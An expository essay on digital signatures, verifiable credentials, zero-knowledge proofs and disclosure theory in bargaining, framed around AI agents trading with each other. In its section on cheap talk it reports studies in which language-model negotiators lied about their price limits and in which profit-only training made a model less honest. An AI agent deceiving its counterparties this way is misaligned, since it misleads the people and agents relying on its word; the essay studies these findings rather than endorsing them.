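# Signed attestations and verifiable commitments in bargaining between advanced agents

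## What does a signed attestation add to a promise?

A signed attestation is a digitally signed statement by a party in a position to know the facts, such as a bank's statement of what a customer has on deposit. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the signer's secret key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Attestations matter in bargaining because each side usually knows things that the other does not, such as how much money it has, what its costs are, and which software it runs. Game theorists call this private information a party's type. A bargainer that cannot tell a solvent partner from an insolvent one may turn down a deal that would have left both sides better off.

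Traders have always faced this problem, and software agents now face it too. For a week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models haggle on behalf of about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and that the owners then met to hand over the goods. Those owners were coworkers, and agents acting for strangers start from a worse position. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that by default such agents may earn little trust from people or from each other, because they can deceive and because whoever deploys them can do so remotely and delete them at will.

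### A deal that fails

Agent A can sell agent B computing capacity that costs A 80 to provide and is worth 120 to B. The price is 100, which B pays after delivery. If B pays, each side gains 20. But some agents in B's position have no money, and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B can pay. If we assume for now that B will pay if it can, A expects to receive 0.6 × 100 = 60 for something that costs 80. A therefore expects to lose 20 and declines.

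A higher price would not make the deal work. A would have to charge 80 / 0.6, or about 133, to cover its cost, and only a B that cannot pay would agree to that price for something worth 120. Payment in advance would protect A, but B would then have to trust A to deliver.

In this case, B can pay the 100, since it holds reserves of 730. It wants A to know that it can pay without learning the size of its reserves. Erdogan and colleagues describe the same tension with a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs the ceiling to know when to walk away, but a seller that learned it would know how far to push. Reserves are a less precise guide than a ceiling to what a buyer will pay, but a supplier that sees 730 in the account may well ask for more than 100, in this deal or the next.

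Full disclosure hurts some models when they bargain, but not others. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of the same model haggle over a single good and scored the result from 0 (no deal) to 1 (an equal split). In one condition the agents learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed; in another they learned each other's exact limits. When the agents had six messages to reach a deal, learning the exact limits lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 and raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. B's wish for secrecy is therefore sensible, though not always necessary.

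### Why bare words fail

B could write to A, "I can pay." Economists call this cheap talk, because the message is free to send and binds nobody. Such a message can still inform the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and a recruit, Sally, who knows her own ability. Rayco wants her in the demanding job only if she is able. If Sally also wants the job that suits her ability, because the wrong one would bore or overwhelm her, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able whether or not she is, and Rayco learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then.

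"I can pay" fails that test badly. A solvent B gains 20 if A believes it. An insolvent B gains 120, since it gets the capacity and pays nothing. Both send the message, so A still puts the chance at 60% after reading it and still declines. (A can take some of B's other statements at face value. If B says which kind of chip its software needs, a lie would only get it the wrong chips.)

Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, but the evidence on language models is not encouraging. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. One of the five, GPT-5.2, then read each exchange, knowing both sides' true limits, and graded each agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Where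 only one side knew both limits, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one bargain, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. The dishonesty earned the informed agents nothing, since the uninformed side usually opened with a bold offer and came away with more than half of the gains.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, purely to maximise its profit, with no reward for deception. Prices shifted in its favour by 35 to 47% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 when it was trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it was trained as a seller. In *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation contest between different models, an agent that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these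 and may behave better, but whatever the exact rate, an agent cannot tell which of the statements it receives are lies.

Human buyers react to unverifiable claims much as A does, at least when verifiable claims are also available. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) examined eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to give part of the proceeds to charity. Listings with unverifiable promises were less likely to sell, mostly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when both kinds of charity listing became more common. Sellers who made unverifiable promises also had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable donations, so buyers had good reason to be suspicious. Their suspicion was not total, though, since the unverifiable listings that did sell fetched higher prices.

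A would benefit from a message that only a solvent B can send. A well-known example of such a message is a costly signal, such as a degree that only an able worker finds worth the trouble. A signed attestation that B holds enough money works instead because an insolvent B cannot obtain one, provided that nobody can fake the signature and that the signer does not vouch for money that isn't there. B can still stay silent about its funds, but it can no longer lie about them, which is enough to change what A and B can agree on.

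### Has, is, will

Bargainers make claims about what they have, such as "I can pay." They also make claims about what they are or have done. For example, A may say that its machines run only the program B sent, or that it delivered on its last fifty contracts. And they make claims about what they will do, such as "I will pay on delivery" or "I will erase your data."

With holdings, software and past conduct, the fact already exists when the party speaks, so somebody or something may be in a position to know it. For reserves that could be the firm that keeps the account. For software it could be a chip. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can produce a signed attestation that it ran the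 code the customer wanted. (The same post reports a cheap attack on this protection; forged attestations are a large subject of their own.)

Nobody can know what B will do next week, quite possibly not even B, so Farrell and Rabin add a second test for talk about intentions. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has reason to keep it once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes this test between friends who want to eat together. Their example of a promise that fails involves a joint project in which two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but if only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so "I will work hard" is not self-committing. B's promise to pay has the same defect. Once A has delivered, B gains 20 if it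 pays and 120 if it doesn't. Unless something else penalises default, even a B with 730 in the bank has no selfish reason to keep its word.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly distinguishes showing what an agent has done, which can be done through monitoring and reputation, from predicting what it will do, which might be done by reading its code or running it in simulation. An attestation about past behavior can inform a prediction, but it cannot record behavior that has not happened yet.

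### Keys, hashes and signatures

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) credits the idea of the digital signature to a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Each user generates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. To sign a message, the user runs a signing procedure on the message and the secret key. The signature depends on both, so a signature on one message can't be reused for another. Anyone can check the signature with a second procedure, which takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns valid or invalid. If the scheme is sound, the public key is no practical help in signing.

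Most schemes sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint of fixed length, rather than the message itself. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, requires a hash function for which it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or to find any two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If two documents had the same fingerprint, a signature on one would also be valid on the other, so a cheat could get an innocuous document signed and then swap it for its match.

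Goldwasser and colleagues gave "unforgeable" an exact meaning. They ranked what an attacker might achieve, from recovering the secret key, to being able to sign any message, to signing one message it picked beforehand, to signing some message or other, possibly gibberish. They also ranked what the attacker has to work with, from the public key alone up to the power to have the real signer sign messages of the attacker's choice, each chosen after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The standard definition requires that the strongest attacker fail to achieve even the least of these results. The attacker obtains genuine signatures on messages M₁, …, M_q of its choosing and then outputs a message M* and a signature S*. It wins if S* passes the check for M* and M* is not one of the messages the signer already signed. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing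 time wins with more than negligible probability.

An attacker can sometimes choose what gets signed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever people bring in. Similarly, customers of a firm that certifies account balances can choose the figures it signs by moving money in and out. Early signature schemes broke under such attacks. In the basic form of RSA, a widely used system, the signature on a product is the product of the signatures, so an attacker who gets the numbers 6 and 7 signed can multiply the two signatures to get a valid signature on 42. Hashing the message before signing it destroys that relation.

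All of this depends on the signer keeping the key secret and on certain computations staying hard. NIST warns that the algorithms in its 2023 standard are not expected to withstand attacks from a large quantum computer, and it leaves quantum-resistant signatures to separate standards.

### A custodian vouches for B

Suppose B keeps its reserves with a custodian, a firm that holds assets for others. The custodian checks the account and writes that the party with B's public key held 730 at noon today, and that the statement is valid until noon tomorrow. It hashes the text, signs the hash with its secret key and sends the text and signature to B. When B wants to deal with A, it passes them on. A hashes the text it received and uses the custodian's public key to check that the signature matches the hash. If B had changed 730 to 7,300, the hash would have been different and the check would have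 failed.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for such documents, calls the custodian the issuer, B the holder and A the verifier. The custodian does not need to know who A is or that B is negotiating, and B can show the same statement to ten suppliers. In this plain form, the statement also reveals the figure of 730 to each supplier. To avoid this, the custodian could sign "at least 100" instead, or B could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

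A does need the custodian's real public key, because anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim, in NIST's example, that the signatory was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular owner. A certificate is itself a signed attestation, so A must already trust some key.

### What the signature leaves open

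NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* lists two things a signature assures: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has changed it since. Sporny and colleagues separate verification, which establishes that a statement is authentic and current, from validation, in which the verifier decides by its own rules whether to rely on it. They say that a verifiable credential need not be true.

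The custodian may have misread the account, taken a bribe, or counted money that B borrowed for the morning. In each case A receives a false statement with a valid signature.

The statement may also be out of date. B can hold 730 at noon and spend it by one o'clock. The web standard lets an issuer set start and end dates for a credential's validity and say where A can check whether the issuer has revoked it. Both are optional, and a credential with no dates counts as valid indefinitely. Even a credential that is valid for one day leaves B most of that day to empty the account.

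A also needs to know whether the reserves belong to the agent presenting the statement. The holder of a credential is often its subject but need not be (a parent may hold a child's), and an agent with no money could obtain B's statement and present it as its own. Goldwasser and colleagues note that passing around an authentic signature is not forgery, so an unforgeable signature does not prevent this. A better defence is for the statement to name B's public key and for A to send a fresh random string that the presenter must sign with the matching secret key. A valid signature shows that whoever signed the string controls B's key.

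### Two meanings of "commitment"

A statement can be true, current and about the right party without settling whether B will pay. For that, B needs a commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines as binding oneself to a course of action so that one can't go back on it, or would lose something by doing so. A commitment is credible if others believe the party will follow through, and verifiable if the counterparty can check that it is binding.

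A signature provides evidence that a promise was made, but does not by itself create a commitment. If B signs "I will pay 100 on delivery," A can show the signed promise to a third party, and B cannot easily deny having made it. B has a reason to pay if a court could use this evidence to seize its assets, or if it would forfeit a deposit, as long as it would lose more than the 100 it saves by defaulting. If no one can impose such a loss, the signature only helps A prove that B broke its promise.

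Cryptographers use "commitment" to mean something else, a sealed value that its maker can open later but cannot change. B can make one by joining the number 730 to a long random string, hashing the two together and publishing the hash. To open it, B reveals the number and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. B cannot open it as 500, because that would take a second input with the same hash. The random string keeps A from discovering the number by hashing every plausible figure until one matches. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) relies on values of this sort. An agent asking for permission to act publishes the hash of its request and keeps the request itself private.

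A cryptographic commitment stops an agent from changing a value it has sealed, but doesn't otherwise constrain what the agent does. B can seal "730" and still refuse to pay. The seal also doesn't guarantee that the number is true, since an agent with an empty account can seal 730 just as easily. A has reason to care about the sealed figure only once someone like the custodian has signed it.

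## What is it worth to be able to prove a claim?

A signed statement that B can pay changes A's decision. Without one, A expects to lose 20 by selling at 100, and would still expect to lose 8 by selling at 120, the most that B could gain from the capacity. If every solvent B can prove that it has the money, A can sell only to buyers that show proof, and each sale gives A and B 20 apiece. Before anyone knows whether B is solvent, the ability to prove solvency is therefore worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, split equally between A and B. An insolvent B loses nothing, since A would not have sold to it anyway.

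The figure of 24 depends on how suspicious A was initially. If A had put the chance of payment at 90%, it would have sold at 100 without proof and expected to gain 10. Proof would raise that to 0.9 × 20 = 18, because A would no longer spend 80 on supplying the one buyer in ten that cannot pay. But that buyer would lose capacity it values at 120, so the total expected gain would fall from 40 to 36. Proof therefore increases the total gain when distrust would have blocked the deal, but mainly protects the seller when the deal would have gone ahead anyway.

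The same numbers limit what a proof can cost. At a price of 100, a solvent B would pay up to 20 for one. If the custodian charged 30, the deal could go ahead only if A cut its price to share the expense. Above 40, the charge would exceed what A and B together gain from the deal.

### When both sides have a secret

B hides from A whether A will get paid. In ordinary haggling over a price, the seller instead hides the lowest price they would take, and the buyer hides the highest price they would pay. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under fairly general conditions, hiding these prices must prevent some worthwhile deals.

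Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, worth v₁ to the seller and v₂ to the buyer. Each party knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a known range in which every value has positive probability density. The two ranges overlap, so it is not certain in advance whether a trade makes sense. Both parties care only about their expected gains. Ideally, they would bargain by a procedure with these properties:

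- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does (ex post efficiency).
- Neither party can gain by acting as if its value were different (incentive compatibility).
- Neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part (individual rationality).
- The seller receives what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

No procedure has all four, whether it is one sealed bid or a month of haggling. For any set of rules, one can imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their values in confidence and then plays the original game on their behalf, as they would have played it. Anyone with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had a reason to play the original game differently, so it is enough to study procedures in which both parties report honestly. Economists call this result the revelation principle.

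The rest of the proof uses the fact that traders can imitate others with different values. A buyer whose value is higher than v by a small amount δ can behave as a buyer with value v would. She would then get the object just as often and pay just as much, but it would be worth δ more to her each time. To stop her from imitating, the procedure has to leave her better off than the buyer with value v by at least δ times that buyer's probability of trade. Sellers with low values can imitate sellers with higher ones in the same way. Adding up these increments gives the least that each type of buyer and seller must earn, and the two sides' totals come to more than the trade produces.

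If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then under efficient trade a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v. She must therefore gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By symmetry, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. But the total gains from trade average only 1/6, so someone outside the deal would have to contribute at least another 1/6.

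Without that subsidy, the best available procedure in this case is a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied, often called the split-the-difference double auction. Buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the game's linear equilibrium, the seller asks 2v₁/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v₂/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v₂ exceeds v₁ by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they miss a deal worth 0.2. The difference d = v₂ − v₁ has density 1 − d for positive values, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The parties miss the 44% of worthwhile deals that offer the smallest gains.

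A broker who controls the trade and wants to profit from it reduces the gains from trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker would allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which cuts the total gain to 1/12, half the maximum.

The theorem depends on values that vary continuously. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, then produces every worthwhile trade. But Myerson and Satterthwaite note that adding even a small probability density throughout both ranges makes efficiency impossible again.

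### What proof changes, and why a valuation is hard to prove

If the parties can verify each other's types, the argument fails at the imitation step. A buyer who has to prove her value cannot pass for one with a lower value, so the procedure no longer has to reward her for honesty. A simple rule then achieves the full 1/6. Both sides prove their values and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher, and there is no deal if either refuses. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove more generally that agents no longer face the incentive-compatibility constraint if they can verify one another's private information and bind themselves in advance.

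Binding the seller to terms in advance matters as much as the proof. If the seller can set a final price after seeing proof that the buyer's value is 0.8, it will charge 0.8.

A proof also needs a signer who knows whether the claim is true. The custodian knows what B has on deposit because it keeps the account. But nobody keeps a record of the most that B would pay for computing capacity, which depends on B's plans, its alternatives and how badly it needs the work done. Documents can still narrow the range of plausible values. A's electricity bills are evidence of its costs, and a rival supplier's signed quote of 110 shows that a sensible B would pay A no more than that for the same capacity.

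An AI agent may even have its limit in writing, like the buyer's agent with a $1,000 ceiling that Erdogan and colleagues describe. But a user who expects the seller to ask for signed instructions can sign two sets and show the one with the lower ceiling. A minimum is easier to prove than a maximum. B only has to show that it has at least 100, which an agent with an empty account cannot do. A haggling buyer who wants to show that she would pay no more than a certain figure has to prove that no larger budget exists anywhere.

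### Secrets about the alternative to a deal

Parties can sometimes keep information private without losing any deals. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies two parties who know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and know that some agreement is better for both than none. Each is unsure only of the other's outside option, which is what the other would get without a deal. If A and B both know that a sale at 100 is better for each of them than their outside option, they can settle on 100 and lose nothing.

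But they cannot let the price depend on B's unverified claims about its alternatives. Suppose B says that a rival has offered it the same capacity at 110, so that it could gain 10 without A. If A believed this and agreed to split the remaining 30 equally, the price would fall to 95. But if the claim always earned a discount and never put the deal at risk, every B would make it. Van Damme and Lang prove that when the parties can pay each other and every combination of outside options is possible, a procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement cannot give a party a higher expected payoff for having a better outside option. This holds even when the two outside options are correlated, so that each party can infer something about the other's option from its own.

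This conflicts with well-known negotiating advice, which they quote from the handbook *Getting to Yes*: "The better your BATNA, the greater your power." (A BATNA is the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) The advice works if the other side can see the alternative. A signed quote from the rival would let B get the price down to 95. This would shift 5 from A to B, but the pair would gain nothing overall, since they would have traded anyway.

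### Private information as a cause of war

Private information can also lead to losses much greater than a missed sale. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things of value, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20 and give everything to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could hold such incompatible estimates only if they had different information. He then asks what stops them from sharing it and finding a settlement.

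He answers that each side wants a good settlement as well as a peaceful one, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. In his model, one state decides how much of a disputed territory to take, and the other then decides whether to go to war. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for doesn't change the risk of war. Whatever its true intentions, it would make the announcement that led the first state to take the least territory, so the first state learns nothing from it.

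In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect. A state can make its warnings more convincing by mobilising troops, but this works because it is dangerous, and it may help cause the war.

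A proof of strength would carry the same information without that danger. It might carry too much, though, as another of Fearon's cases illustrates. Before their war with Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought that Japan's chances were about even if it attacked at once, and he had better grounds for his estimate. Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. The Russians would not have believed a mere announcement to this effect. A full account of how Japan planned to win might have convinced them, but it would also have helped them prepare, and so made the plan less likely to succeed. (DiGiovanni and Clifton build a model around a similar case, in which inspectors cannot assess an army's strength without also discovering its weak point.)

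### Why silence gives a party away

Once some parties can prove a claim, others draw conclusions from silence. Suppose the work of five suppliers is worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a customer who cannot tell them apart and pays whatever it expects the work to be worth. Each supplier can prove its quality at no cost. If they all stay silent, the customer pays the average, 60, so the suppliers at 100 and 80 do better by proving their quality. The customer then knows that a silent supplier is one of the other three, and pays 40. The supplier at 60 now does better by proving its quality too, which lowers the price for silence to 30, and the supplier at 40 follows. Only the supplier at 20 has nothing to gain from proof, and the customer can infer its quality from its silence.

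Economists call this process unravelling. The standard sources are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom notes that his argument is essentially the same as Grossman's. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and wants the buyer to purchase as much as possible. He can withhold any of the data but cannot falsify it. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase in every equilibrium in which the buyer draws a reasonable conclusion from any report the salesman might make.

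The proof is short. The salesman can always report everything, so he never settles for a report that leads the buyer to underestimate the product. The buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. If they are right on average and never too low, they can never be too high either.

Between A and B, the inference takes only one step. If every solvent B can prove its solvency for free, A can safely treat a silent B as insolvent. B is formally free to stay silent, but it has to disclose if it wants the deal, and that pressure can itself cause harm.

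Milgrom acknowledges that his model assumes a lot. In it, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which few real buyers can do.

### Where the chain stops

Unravelling may stop early if proof costs something. Suppose quality varies evenly from 0 to 100 and a proof costs 10. Suppliers below 20 then stay silent. Their average quality is 10, so the customer pays 10 to anyone who shows no proof. A supplier at exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, because with a proof it collects 20 but pays 10 for the proof. Jovanovic and Verrecchia developed models of this kind in the early 1980s.

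It may also stop if the customer is unsure whether a supplier has any proof to show, as in a 1985 model by Dye. A supplier with bad evidence can then stay silent and look like one with no evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test occasionally yields no clear result. When the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing, and the buyer cannot be sure that the silence means low quality. If half of the suppliers on the 0 to 100 scale have no proof, those with proof stay silent whenever their quality is below about 41.

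Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that covers both obstacles. Write q for the share of suppliers with no proof, c for the cost of proof, and τ for the quality below which a supplier that has proof keeps quiet. If quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, the equation reduces to

q(1/2 − τ + c) = (1 − q)(τ²/2 − cτ).

Solving it for a few cases, and multiplying by 100, gives these thresholds for silence:

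| Cost of proof | All suppliers have proof | 10% have none | 50% have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 41 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 52 |

As proof becomes easier to produce and more common, fewer suppliers can hide by staying silent. But many still can, even when only one supplier in ten has a genuine excuse for not offering proof.

Full disclosure is still possible when proof has a cost. Suppose the five suppliers from the earlier example have to pay 15 for proof. If the customer takes silence to mean a quality of 20, the supplier at 40 will pay 15 to raise its price by 20, and the better suppliers will pay too. If the customer instead expects the suppliers at 40 and 20 both to stay silent, it pays a silent supplier 30, and the supplier at 40 would net only 25 by proving its quality. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Bertomeu and colleagues identify broader conditions under which full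 disclosure survives a cost, for instance when very bad outcomes are common enough that silence would suggest one.

The gap in value between neighbouring types affects whether sellers certify. In a different model, from *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers hide the age of their information about something that keeps changing. A day-old reading is worth much more than a week-old one, but readings from 50 and 51 weeks ago are worth almost the same. However small the cost of certification, the difference falls below it at some age, and sellers whose information is older than that stay silent.

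Bertomeu and colleagues treat doubt about whether a party has proof as a special case of disclosure cost, in which the cost is either zero or infinite and only the party knows which. Their model also allows for costs in between. When they fitted it to a sample of earnings forecasts by company managers, they estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which the classical models cannot explain because managers in those models disclose only news that serves them better than silence.

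### When disclosure would cost a party its margin

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers want buyers to think as highly of their goods as possible. A buyer facing a seller's final offer instead wants the seller to think she values the good very little. If she proves her exact value, the seller charges exactly that and she gains nothing from the deal. Because she has no reason to prove it, the chain of disclosures never starts.

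Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, show that voluntary disclosure can lead to a wide range of outcomes. They compare it with information design, in which the informed party commits in advance to a rule for what the other side will learn. Under their assumptions, the main one being that no type gains by revealing itself fully, voluntary disclosure without commitment can achieve, at least approximately, every pair of payoffs that such a rule can.

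Both sides can benefit when buyers can prove claims about what a good is worth to them. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the good costs the seller nothing. If the seller can't tell buyers apart, it does best to charge 50. Half the buyers accept, and the average gain across all buyers, including those who refuse, is 25 for the seller and 12.5 for the buyer, out of a possible total of 50. If buyers can instead prove which band their value falls in, such as 50 to 100, 25 to 50, 12.5 to 25, and so on, the seller does best to charge the lowest value in each band, because a higher price would lose more in sales than it earned. Every buyer then buys, and the averages rise to 33.3 for the seller and 16.7 for the buyer. A buyer with a value of 30, who would have refused to pay 50, gets the good for 25 without revealing her exact value.

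This arrangement works only if the seller quotes a high price to buyers who prove nothing. With other expectations about silence, the ability to disclose can backfire. In insurance markets, for example, Ali and colleagues find that some equilibria leave customers worse off than if they could not disclose their risks.

A party may also disclose less than it could because the other side has only a few possible responses. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer takes a premium bundle if she expects quality of at least 3/4. In the simplest version, the seller profits only from the bundle. If he always revealed the exact quality, he would sell the bundle a quarter of the time. If he instead proved only that quality is at least 1/2 whenever that is true, the buyer would expect quality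 of exactly 3/4, and he would sell it half the time. A seller with a quality of 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, because the buyer already takes the bundle.

B is in a similar position when the price is fixed at 100. A can only accept or decline, and responds the same way whether B proves a balance of "at least 100" or of 730. The seller's vagueness sometimes leads the buyer to take a bundle she would otherwise have refused, but B's vagueness doesn't harm A, because B can pay in full either way.

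### Which outcome to expect

Many of these games have several equilibria, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, note that most of the literature picks the outcome best for the party receiving the information. They think this choice can rest on implausible interpretations of silence. In one of their examples, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit a voter better. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the right challenger, 0 from electing the wrong one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent, so the incumbent stays in office only if the voter remains uncertain.

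Under the standard equilibrium selection, the voter still learns the truth every time, because the voter treats silence as evidence for one particular challenger. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. Gieczewski and Titova therefore reject any equilibrium that some group of types could upset by announcing a different plan that only they are both able and willing to follow. In the only equilibrium left in this example, the incumbent says nothing and wins.

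The test can also favour partial disclosure. In another example, the sender has a quality worth proving and a second trait it would be hurt by revealing anything about. Full disclosure and complete silence are both equilibria, but neither passes the test. The high-quality types prove their quality and keep the other trait private. Similarly, B would like to prove its solvency without revealing the size of its reserves.

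## How can a party prove one fact about its holdings and hide the rest?

The simplest tool is a statement signed by the custodian that B's reserves are "at least 100", without revealing the exact figure of 730. This is enough for one deal at a known price.

This gets awkward with many suppliers. If the next one wants proof of at least 250, B has to go back to the custodian for a new statement, and the custodian learns roughly what B is about to spend. The custodian could instead sign a set of statements in advance ("at least 50," "at least 100," "at least 200") and let B show whichever it needs, but the set would cover only the facts that someone thought of beforehand.

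Firms that lack a ready-made statement of the fact they want to prove often hand over the underlying records. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a lawsuit by TargetSmart, a campaign-data company that disclosed its source code, client information and supplier contracts during talks with an investment firm. TargetSmart alleged that the investment firm represented its main competitor and had leaked the material in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. A victim who can prove a leak may win damages under such an agreement, but the agreement cannot undo the leak.

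### Showing one field of a signed record

The custodian can also sign a full record once and let B choose which parts to reveal, which is called selective disclosure. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard, describes one method. For each field, such as the currency, the balance or the entry "at least 100: yes," the custodian picks a random string, called a salt, and hashes it together with the field's name and value. It signs the list of hashes and gives B the signed list and all the salts and values. To reveal one field, B sends A the signed list and that field's salt, name and value. A hashes the salt, name and value together and checks that the result is on the list. The salts stop A from guessing the hidden fields, and the custodian can add dummy hashes to disguise how many fields there are.

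When a record is long, a Merkle tree shortens what B has to send. Suppose the record has eight fields. The custodian hashes the eight field hashes in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two into a single root, which is all it signs. To reveal field 3, B sends that field with its salt and three more hashes: the one for field 4, the one covering fields 1 and 2, and the one covering fields 5 to 8. A can then recompute the root. With 1,024 fields, B would send ten extra hashes, which take up 320 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The full list of hashes would take up almost 33,000 bytes. Public logs of website certificates use proofs of this kind, which *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies.

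Lists and trees both reveal a field entirely or not at all, so B can prove "at least 100" only if the custodian included that entry. With both, B also presents the same signature every time, so suppliers who compare signatures can tell that one buyer has approached them all. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen even when the holder reveals no fields. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) discusses a workaround in which the holder obtains many credentials and uses each one once. Verifiers then cannot link two showings unless the issuer, which made every signature, helps them. Even so, the European Union plans to use individually hashed fields in its digital identity wallet, due by the end of 2026, according to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

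### What "zero knowledge" means

A zero-knowledge proof lets B prove a statement about a hidden number without having a field that contains exactly that statement. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined such proofs as conversations between a prover and a verifier, both of whom may flip coins. The conversation must have these properties, apart from a negligible chance of error:

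- If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts (completeness).
- If the statement is false, the verifier does not accept, whatever the prover does (soundness).
- If the statement is true, the verifier could have generated everything it sees without the prover's help, even if it breaks the rules to try to learn more (zero knowledge).

One of their examples shows why the last property has to cover verifiers that break the rules. In arithmetic modulo a large number x, it can be very hard to tell which numbers are squares. The prover can tell, and wants to convince the verifier that a number y is not a square. The verifier squares a random number, secretly flips a coin, and on tails multiplies the square by y. It sends the result and asks whether it is a square. If y is not a square, the prover can always answer correctly, which reveals how the coin fell.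 If y is a square, the verifier sends a square either way, so the prover can only guess how the coin fell. Over 20 rounds, a lying prover has about one chance in a million of guessing right every time.

A verifier that follows this protocol knows each answer in advance, so it learns only that y is not a square. But a verifier that sends the number 42 instead finds out whether 42 is a square, which it may have been unable to compute. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff therefore gave a second version of the protocol that prevents this.

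### Schnorr's protocol, with small numbers

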